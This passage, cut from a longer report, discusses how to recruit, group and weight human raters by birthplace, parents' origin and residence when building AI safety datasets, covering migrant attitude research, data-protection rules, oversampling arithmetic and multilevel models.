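| Sexual content | Sexual morality, Purity | Origin at first, then about midway | Between the two |
| Religious offence | Belief, attachment to a religion | Origin, mainly through religion | Family religion more than either country |
| Gender stereotypes | Views on work and family roles | Both | Mostly residence |
| Hate speech | Sympathy with the target, knowledge of insults | Membership of the target group more than either country | The same |
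| Political content | Trust in institutions, political knowledge | The country that the content is about | Mostly residence |
| Dangerous advice | Concern about physical harm, local knowledge | Little difference, residence where local facts matter | Little difference |

**Sexual content.** Adults' views on homosexuality, abortion and divorce seem to change slowly after they migrate, and a substantial gap remains after 20 years. This favours grouping recent arrivals by origin. In *PluriHarms*, raters who placed more weight on authority and power reacted more strongly to sexual content, which is a little evidence that the relevant values affect ratings. The effect was small, and all the raters were in the United States.

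Religious values were the most persistent of the four sets that Inglehart and Norris compared. When raters judge religious offence, their birthplace is probably useful mostly as a clue to their religion. If so, a Bangladeshi Hindu in London should rate an insult to Islam more like other British Hindus than like Bangladeshi Muslims, and a developer who asks about religion should gain little by also asking about birthplace.

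**Gender stereotypes.** The best evidence comes from *The Effect of Age at Arrival* (Kunievsky, 2026), which compares siblings who came to Britain at different ages. Because siblings share parents and a country of origin, differences between them are more likely to reflect time spent in Britain as children. The sample has about 730 people from around 300 families, who arrived at an average age of five. They rated their agreement with four statements, including one that husbands should earn money while wives look after the home.

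Kunievsky measures the gap between immigrants and people born in Britain by the total variation distance:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of each group who choose answer *k*. The result is the smallest share of immigrants who would have to change their answer for the two groups to match. For the statement about husbands and wives, it was 14.8%. Kunievsky estimates that it would have been 6.3%, or 57% lower, if all the immigrants had arrived at birth. For immigrants from outside Western Europe, the United States and Canada, the gap would have fallen from 20% to 10%. Age at arrival made no clear difference for immigrants from those Western countries.

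These results suggest that Tania's judgments of gender stereotypes will be closer to those of other Londoners than to her mother's, though not identical to either. They are weaker evidence about Rehana, because the sample excluded anyone who arrived after age 18. The comparison also assumes that siblings who arrived at different ages don't differ in other ways that affect their views, though the sibling who was older on arrival is always the elder child.

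**Hate speech.** A rater has to recognise an insult before it can offend them, and people who live in a country are more likely to know its slurs and stereotypes. Once a rater recognises the insult, the most important factor is probably whether it targets people like them. Orlikowski and colleagues note that rater characteristics seem to have the strongest effects when they match the content, as when gay and transgender people judge homophobic comments. Migrants support immigration unusually strongly, which suggests that being a migrant also has a strong effect on how raters judge attacks on immigrants.

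The same attitude can raise one rating and lower another. Someone who disapproves of homosexuality may find a picture of two men kissing harmful and a post attacking gay people harmless. Saakyan and colleagues describe a post that praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries judged it harmful, but only one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries did. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of item, the differences may cancel out, and country will seem not to matter even though it affects the ratings of nearly every item.

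**Political content.** Migrants' confidence in courts, police and government depends almost entirely on the country they live in. This suggests that Rehana would judge a false claim about the British police much as her neighbours do. But if the claim is about an election in Bangladesh, she may know more about the subject than they do and care more about the consequences. A developer should probably match raters of political content to the country it is about.

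**Dangerous advice.** Raters in *PluriHarms* gave higher scores to prompts involving self-harm, crime or danger to children than to prompts with psychological or social consequences. Concern about physical harm is also common everywhere, so country should matter least for this category, except in cases that depend on local facts. For example, advice to buy antibiotics without seeing a doctor may look routine to someone used to Dhaka, where people commonly do so, but reckless to someone used to British rules. A migrant will probably learn such rules within a few years, so residence should matter more than origin.

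Researchers could test some of these predictions with existing data. DIVE contains 300 sexually explicit images and 250 violent ones. If the predictions are right, the gap between raters born in the African-Islamic zone and those born in the English-Speaking zone should be larger for the explicit images than for the violent ones. Saakyan and colleagues estimated a single gap across all the images. Testing the predictions for the second generation would require new data that include parents' birthplace.

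## How to stratify a safety dataset

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot in Britain and can pay 600 people to judge its replies. The developer should first decide whom the ratings will represent, then settle what to ask raters before recruiting anyone, because it can rarely ask them later where their parents were born.

### State the target population

The target population determines who is eligible to rate, even if another variable predicts ratings better. A chatbot released commercially in Britain can harm anyone who uses it there, so the natural target is everyone who lives in Britain, and eligibility depends on residence. If a developer wants to know how people of Bangladeshi culture judge the replies, eligibility depends on origin, and the target includes Rehana in London, Kamal in Dubai and, above all, people in Bangladesh. If a government wants to know what voters would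 accept, the target is the electorate, and eligibility depends on citizenship or voting rights.

"Everyone who lives in Britain" still needs a definition, and the large values surveys offer two. In the wave that began in 2017, the World Values Survey covered adults who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, regardless of nationality, citizenship or language. The European Social Survey (2022) uses a similar definition for people aged 15 and over, but it asks where a person's main home is and excludes visitors staying for less than six months. A Filipino nurse who moved to London last month on a three-year contract is therefore eligible for the European Social Survey but not yet for the World Values Survey. She might have to wait longer under the rule in *The World Values Survey*, WVS Indonesia's summary of the survey's standards, which counts migrant workers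 only after 24 months.

National teams also apply the definitions differently. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand* reports that the team drew its sample from the electoral roll, which lists citizens and permanent residents. Its *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* describes a sample that included temporary residents and excluded only people in institutions, people in hotels, and guests who had come for two or three days. The national averages behind the Inglehart–Welzel map therefore describe slightly different kinds of population.

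For a safety dataset, the European rule is the better starting point if the developer also records when each rater arrived in the country. An analyst can later exclude people who have been there for less than six or 24 months, but can't add people the developer never recruited.

Language can exclude people who meet the group's definition. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 12 Survey Specification* (2024) requires a translation into every language that at least 5% of a country's population speak as their first language, and the World Values Survey sets its threshold at 15%. Neither rule would require a Bengali questionnaire in Britain. If the chatbot replies are in English, the developer has a good reason to recruit only people who can read English, but it should then describe its target population as English-reading residents.

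### Record the facts that define groups

Each question on the form should have a use that the developer can name in advance.

| Question | Use |
|---|---|
| Country of birth | Identifies the first generation |
| Each parent's country of birth | Identifies the second generation and its origin |
| Country of residence | Shows who belongs to the target population |
| Year of arrival | Gives age at arrival and years of residence |
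| First language and languages read well | Shows which items the rater can judge |
| Religion and its importance, where lawful | Separates religion from birthplace |
| Self-described culture, optional | Shows which heritage the rater identifies with |
| Citizenship or voting rights | Only if the target is an electorate or the items concern immigration |

The developer should put these questions in the study itself, because platform profiles can be out of date. It should also tell raters to name countries by their present borders. Rehana's parents were born before 1971, when Bangladesh was part of Pakistan, so without that instruction she might reasonably answer "Pakistan".

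### Check the data-protection rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain copied into its own law, restricts some of these questions. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits using data that reveal ethnic origin or religious belief unless an exception applies. One exception is a person's explicit consent for a specified purpose, although national law can rule out consent in some cases. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* also lists exceptions for research and statistics.

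Country of birth isn't listed as special category data, but the way a developer uses it can bring it under the same rules. According to *What is special category data?*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, data fall into this category if an organisation intends to infer ethnicity or religion from them, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference, however confident it is that the inference is right. The rule probably doesn't cover a developer that records Rehana's birthplace to find out how long she has lived in Britain, but it does cover one that uses her birthplace to infer that she is Muslim. That developer should usually ask about religion openly and obtain consent, which also gives it more accurate data.

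A good purpose is not enough to justify using special category data. Organisations also need valid consent or another listed condition, and the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* tells those with neither to change their plans. The details may change, because the ICO's *Special category data* has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

France is stricter about ethnicity. *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), from the French data-protection regulator CNIL, covers employers' staff diversity surveys. These surveys may not ask about ethnicity or race, because the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that this would breach the principle of equality before the law. *Measuring diversity at work*, a commentary on the draft by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that employers may still ask for objective facts,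 such as where employees or their parents were born. A rater pool isn't a staff survey, but CNIL notes that some of its advice can apply elsewhere after a case-by-case analysis.

The regulator's model question on birthplace offers four answers besides "prefer not to say": mainland France, overseas France, another European country, or a country outside Europe. These broad answers protect privacy, but they would put people born in Bangladesh, Brazil and Japan in one group. A developer that needs to group raters by cultural zone has to collect more detailed data and protect it in other ways.

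The main danger is that several harmless facts together identify someone. CNIL gives the example of a 31-year-old woman who has worked as a lawyer in a company's legal department for eight months. If nobody else fits that description, removing her name doesn't make her anonymous. In a pool of 600, Rehana could easily be the only 50-year-old woman who was born in Bangladesh and came to Britain at 21. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting more data about raters makes identifying them easier.

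The developer can reduce the risk by publishing less detail than it collects: age in bands, arrival before or after age 15, and cultural zone instead of country. The European Social Survey requires its national teams to remove or recode identifying variables before release, and to delete the key that links answers to names once the data are public. Outside researchers couldn't use the coarser data to compare birthplace with residence country by country, but the developer can let them apply for access to the detailed file under a confidentiality agreement, or run their analyses for them.

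Payment makes it harder to judge whether raters freely consent to disclose their religion. If a platform offers a well-paid study only to people who declare a certain religion, raters of that religion who keep it private miss the chance to earn that money. The developer should therefore recruit by birthplace and residence, ask about religion within the study with a "prefer not to say" option, and pay raters the same whatever they answer.

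### Form the groups

The developer first groups raters by country of residence, then divides each country's raters into natives, second-generation immigrants and first-generation immigrants. A native here means someone born in the country to two parents also born there.

People who arrived as children usually have attitudes closer to the second generation's than to those of adult migrants, so the developer can analyse people who arrived before 15 with the second generation. It should mark them in the data so that others can regroup them. The developer can also use parents' birthplace to catch the occasional person who is wrongly grouped with migrants. For example, someone born on an army base in Germany to British parents and brought to Britain at two is a migrant by birthplace, but belongs with natives for most purposes.

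If there are enough raters, the developer divides migrants and their children by cultural zone of origin. A hundred raters per group is a reasonable aim for measuring averages, and groups of fewer than about 50 are better merged. Raters with origins in a country that has no assigned zone, such as Sri Lanka, should go into a group for other origins. They live in the target country, so dropping them would make the sample less representative.

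Under these rules, Rehana belongs to the first generation from the African-Islamic zone, and Tania belongs to the second generation with the same origin. Kamal isn't in the British dataset. He would join a Bangladeshi-origin dataset as an emigrant, and the developer should analyse his ratings separately from those of people living in Bangladesh.

### What the wrong group costs

Grouping raters by residence instead of origin can change a group's average by several points. Suppose that 40% of natives in one country would call a certain reply harmful, compared with 60% of people in the country its migrants come from. The origin gap is 20 points. If the migrants' views have shifted halfway toward the natives', 50% of migrants would call the reply harmful.

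If migrants make up 20% of a residence group, its average is 42% (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50), 2 points above the natives' average. That figure is correct for everyone who lives in the country, and is an error only if the developer presents it as the view of people who grew up there. A developer that recruits only natives to represent all residents would report 40% instead of 42%.

Now suppose the developer wants to know what people living in the country of origin think, but 60% of its origin group are emigrants. The group's average is 54% (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50), which is 6 points too low. If every rater is an emigrant, the error is 10 points.

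In general, let *G* be the origin gap and *k* the share of it that migrants keep. If *m* is the share of migrants in the residence group and *e* the share of emigrants in the origin group, the two shifts are

$$\text{residence shift} = m\,k\,G \qquad \text{origin shift} = e\,(1-k)\,G$$

With the shares used here, the origin group has the larger error when migrants keep less than three-quarters of the gap, and both shifts are 3 points at exactly three-quarters. Recent arrivals might keep more than three-quarters of the gap on sexual morality, but migrants keep far less of it on confidence in the courts. An origin group recruited abroad is therefore most misleading for attitudes that change quickly after people move.

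Recruiting more raters of the same kind doesn't reduce these errors, and they can reverse a decision. If 55% of people in the country of origin and 35% in the new country would call a reply harmful, and emigrants again fall halfway between, then 49% of the mixed group would call it harmful. A developer that blocks replies when a majority objects would allow this one.

### Oversample small groups and weight them back

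A sample in proportion to the population would contain very few members of some groups. The European Social Survey allows teams to oversample a group that is too small to analyse otherwise, and has done so for East Germany and for non-Jewish areas of Israel. The developer then corrects the overall average by giving each rater in group *g* the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

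The next table divides the 600 raters in two ways. The population shares and the opinions, which are about a single reply, are invented. The standard error, in percentage points, measures how far a sample's result typically falls from the true figure by chance. Adult migrants arrived at 15 or later, and the second generation includes people who arrived younger.

| Group | Share of adults | Call the reply harmful | Raters in proportion (standard error) | Raters with oversampling (standard error) | Weight with oversampling |
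|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 72% | 40% | 432 (2.4) | 300 (2.8) | 1.44 |
| Second generation | 10% | 45% | 60 (6.4) | 100 (5.0) | 0.60 |
| Adult migrants, African-Islamic zone | 6% | 50% | 36 (8.3) | 100 (5.0) | 0.36 |
| Adult migrants, other zones | 12% | 45% | 72 (5.9) | 100 (5.0) | 0.72 |
| All residents | 100% | 41.7% | 600 (2.0) | 600 (2.2) | – |

Without the weights, the oversampled pool would give an overall average of 43.3%, which is 1.6 points too high. With them, the average is right but slightly less precise than a proportional sample's. The European Social Survey measures this loss with a design effect:

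$$\text{deff} = \frac{n \sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of raters and *w* is each rater's weight. The design effect is 1.20, so the 600 raters estimate the overall average about as precisely as 498 raters in a proportional sample (600 divided by the unrounded design effect). The loss of precision is larger than in the survey's example, where doubling a fifth of the population's chance of selection gives a design effect of 1.08.

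In return, the standard error falls from 8.3 to 5.0 points for adult migrants from the African-Islamic zone, and from 8.7 to 5.7 points for the difference between them and natives. Going further, to 150 raters in each group, would be wasteful because the standard error of the difference would stay at 5.7 points, while the design effect would rise to 2.19 and the effective sample would fall to 275. The loss of precision among natives would offset the gain among migrants.

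Even a standard error of 5.7 points is too large to establish a 10-point difference on a single reply. Averages over many replies are much more precise. Suppose each rater judges 50 replies, and the share they call harmful varies between raters in the same group with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between natives and these migrants is then 2.3 points, which is small enough to establish a 10-point difference.

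The weights depend on population figures that may be uncertain. The census for England and Wales records country of birth and year of arrival but not parents' birthplace, so a developer would have to estimate the size of the second generation from surveys. In this example, if the second generation were really 14% of adults instead of 10%, and natives were 68%, the overall average would rise by only 0.2 points.

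Weights can't make volunteers representative of their group. The European Social Survey selects people at random and forbids quotas, whereas a developer that fills quotas on a platform gets whoever signs up. If Bangladeshi-born workers on the platform are younger and better educated than other Bangladeshi-born Londoners, giving each of them a weight of 0.36 doesn't correct the difference. Balancing age, gender and education within each group helps, but only with the characteristics that the developer measures.

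### Give every group the same items

Each group should rate every reply, but individual raters don't have to. If the 600 raters judge 50 replies each, they produce 30,000 ratings, enough for 60 on each of 500 replies. Natives would give 30 of those 60, and each of the other groups would give ten. The developer should assign replies to raters at random within each group, so that no group gets an unusually offensive selection.

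Ten ratings per group is well above the minimum of three that Saakyan and colleagues used to identify culturally sensitive items. Overlap on this scale is feasible, since at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 prompts in the dataset from Zhang and colleagues. But when opinion is evenly split, the standard error for ten raters is still about 16 percentage points, so an apparent disagreement on one reply is a reason to collect more ratings of it before treating it as a finding.

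More raters usually help more than more ratings from the same people. The European Social Survey has a formula for the precision lost when interviewers question several people in one neighbourhood, who tend to resemble one another. It works equally well for several ratings by one person:

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

Here *b* is the number of ratings per rater and *ρ* is the share of variation that lies between raters, which was about 0.4 in the D3 data. With 50 ratings per rater, the design effect is 20.6, so 30,000 ratings are equivalent to only about 1,460 independent ones. If 1,200 raters judged 25 replies each, the same number of ratings would be equivalent to about 2,830. The calculation leaves out differences between items, which affect all groups alike when they rate the same items.

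### Fit origin and residence together

The developer can then estimate the influence of origin and residence in one multilevel model:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta}_B^{\top}\mathbf{B}_i + \boldsymbol{\beta}_P^{\top}\mathbf{P}_i + \boldsymbol{\beta}_R^{\top}\mathbf{R}_i + \boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\top}\mathbf{X}_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

As in the models that Saakyan and colleagues fitted, *H* is the harm score that rater *i* gives item *j*, and *u*, *v* and ε are the rater effect, the item effect and the residual. **B** indicates the zone where the rater was born, **P** the zone where their parents were born, and **R** the country where the rater lives. **X** contains characteristics such as age and gender. If a rater's parents were born in different zones, **P** can count each zone as one half.

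Suppose that British natives give a set of replies an average score of 1.0. People like Tania, born in Britain to parents born in Bangladesh, average 1.1, Bangladeshi-born adults in Britain average 1.2, and people living in Bangladesh average 1.4. If the groups are otherwise similar, then in the model, having parents born in Bangladesh adds 0.1 points, being born there adds another 0.1, and living there adds 0.2. Origin and residence each account for half of the 0.4-point gap.

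This separation requires raters in both countries. If everyone lives in Britain, **R** is the same for all of them and the model can't estimate its effect. The developer could add years since arrival as a partial substitute, but long-settled migrants may already have differed from recent ones when they arrived. Even with raters in both countries, the residence term includes any difference between people who emigrated and people who stayed.

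The additive model also assumes that living in Britain shifts everyone's ratings by the same amount, wherever they come from. A developer with several thousand raters can test that assumption by adding a term for each combination of origin and residence, but most datasets would have too few raters in each combination. The developer should fit the model with and without ethnicity and religion and publish both versions, since these characteristics may be part of what parents pass on. Because the effect of origin probably depends on the type of harm, the developer should also estimate it separately for categories such as sexual content and dangerous advice.

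### Cost and small groups

Finding the raters may cost more than paying them. If 6% of the people on a platform are adult migrants from the African-Islamic zone, a developer has to screen about 1,670 people to find 100, compared with 600 for a proportional sample. The screening survey takes only a minute or two, so a large developer can afford this, but not once quotas multiply. Filling Rastogi and colleagues' 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity in each of five origin groups, with about 24 people per combination, would take 3,600 raters. Setting separate quotas for age and for gender within each origin group, instead of a quota for every combination, prevents the worst imbalances at a fraction of the cost.

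A developer who fills a missing group with simulated raters would still need real raters from that group to check whether the simulation is accurate. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four language models could predict if raters from each quadrant of the Inglehart–Welzel map would find an item unsafe. On D3, the only dataset in the test with raters from all four quadrants, the models didn't consistently do better than a rule that called everything unsafe. All four models were fairly small, and stronger ones might do better.

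### Stereotypes and disagreement

Saakyan and colleagues warn that readers may use group data to generalise about individuals, and that the cultural map may itself stigmatise developing countries. Leaving origin out of the data would avoid this, but it would also hide cases in which a system harms migrants more than others. It is better to publish the overlap between groups along with the averages. In the allocation example, 40% of natives and 50% of adult migrants from the African-Islamic zone call the reply harmful. A native and a migrant picked at random would agree half the time, and in two out of five disagreements the native would be the one who objected. The label "raters born in Bangladesh" is also better than "Bangladeshi values", which claims much more than the developer recorded.

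The developer also has to decide what to do when the groups disagree. If it blocks every reply that a majority in any group finds harmful, adding a group can increase the number of blocked replies but never reduce it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to needless refusals and censorship, and suggest adjusting a model to where people use it. The developer should choose its rule before it sees the ratings, or it may be tempted to pick the one that favours its product.

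### A minimum version

A developer that can afford only 200 raters should still ask them for their country of birth, parents' countries of birth, country of residence and year of arrival. It can then sort them into two groups, natives and everyone else. With the same population shares as before, 120 natives and 80 others would have weights of 1.2 and 0.7. This gives a design effect of only 1.06 and a standard error for all residents of about 3.6 points on a single reply. The group of 80 is too mixed to describe any one culture, but it can show that people with a migrant background see a type of content differently, which would justify a larger study.

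With so few raters, the developer should also cut the number of items rather than the number of ratings per item. A language model may help choose which items to keep. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to distinguish culturally sensitive items from items that every quadrant considered safe. The better model reached an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and labelling every item as sensitive would score 0.67. Because the improvement is small, the developer should include some randomly chosen items to see what the model misses.

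The four questions are worth asking even if there is no money for quotas. They add little to the cost of a study, and without them nobody can later check who the raters were.

### The alternative of stratifying by value quadrant

Saakyan and colleagues instead advise developers to recruit by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. For raters who haven't described their own culture or answered a values survey, they suggest using country of longest residence or birth to assign the quadrant. Both approaches use multilevel models and avoid relying on present residence alone, but they differ in how they handle migrants and in whom the result represents.

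The recommendation doesn't specify whether country of birth or country of longest residence takes priority, so Rehana could be in either Bangladesh's quadrant or Britain's. A developer that records her birthplace and year of arrival doesn't have to choose between the two countries, because the model can use both facts.

Quadrants are also very broad. Saakyan and colleagues point out that a quadrant can combine the Confucian and Orthodox European zones, which differ substantially. In their tests, quadrants fitted the ratings better than zones in four of the eight datasets, including D3 and DIVE, partly because quadrants need fewer parameters. But in PRISM, the zone of a rater's birth country had a detectable effect, while the quadrant did not (*p* = 0.734).

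People in the same country also fall into different quadrants. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and picked the reply they preferred for each. For most requests, the options included replies expressing opposite values on one of the map's two axes. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly within each of the four quadrants. A developer that recruits Indians to represent one quadrant will therefore also get many people who prefer the replies associated with another. If it needs people with particular values, it should ask recruits about their values.

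The larger difference is in the target population. A sample with equal numbers from the four quadrants doesn't represent Britain, its electorate or people of Bangladeshi origin. It doesn't represent the world either, because the quadrants differ greatly in population size. Without a stated target population, the developer can't weight the ratings to match it.

Quadrants are still useful when a developer wants to find replies that might cause offence somewhere in the world but can't recruit in dozens of countries. The developer could choose, for example, two countries from each quadrant, and then group the raters in each country by residence, generation and origin. The data could then also represent the people who live in each of those countries.
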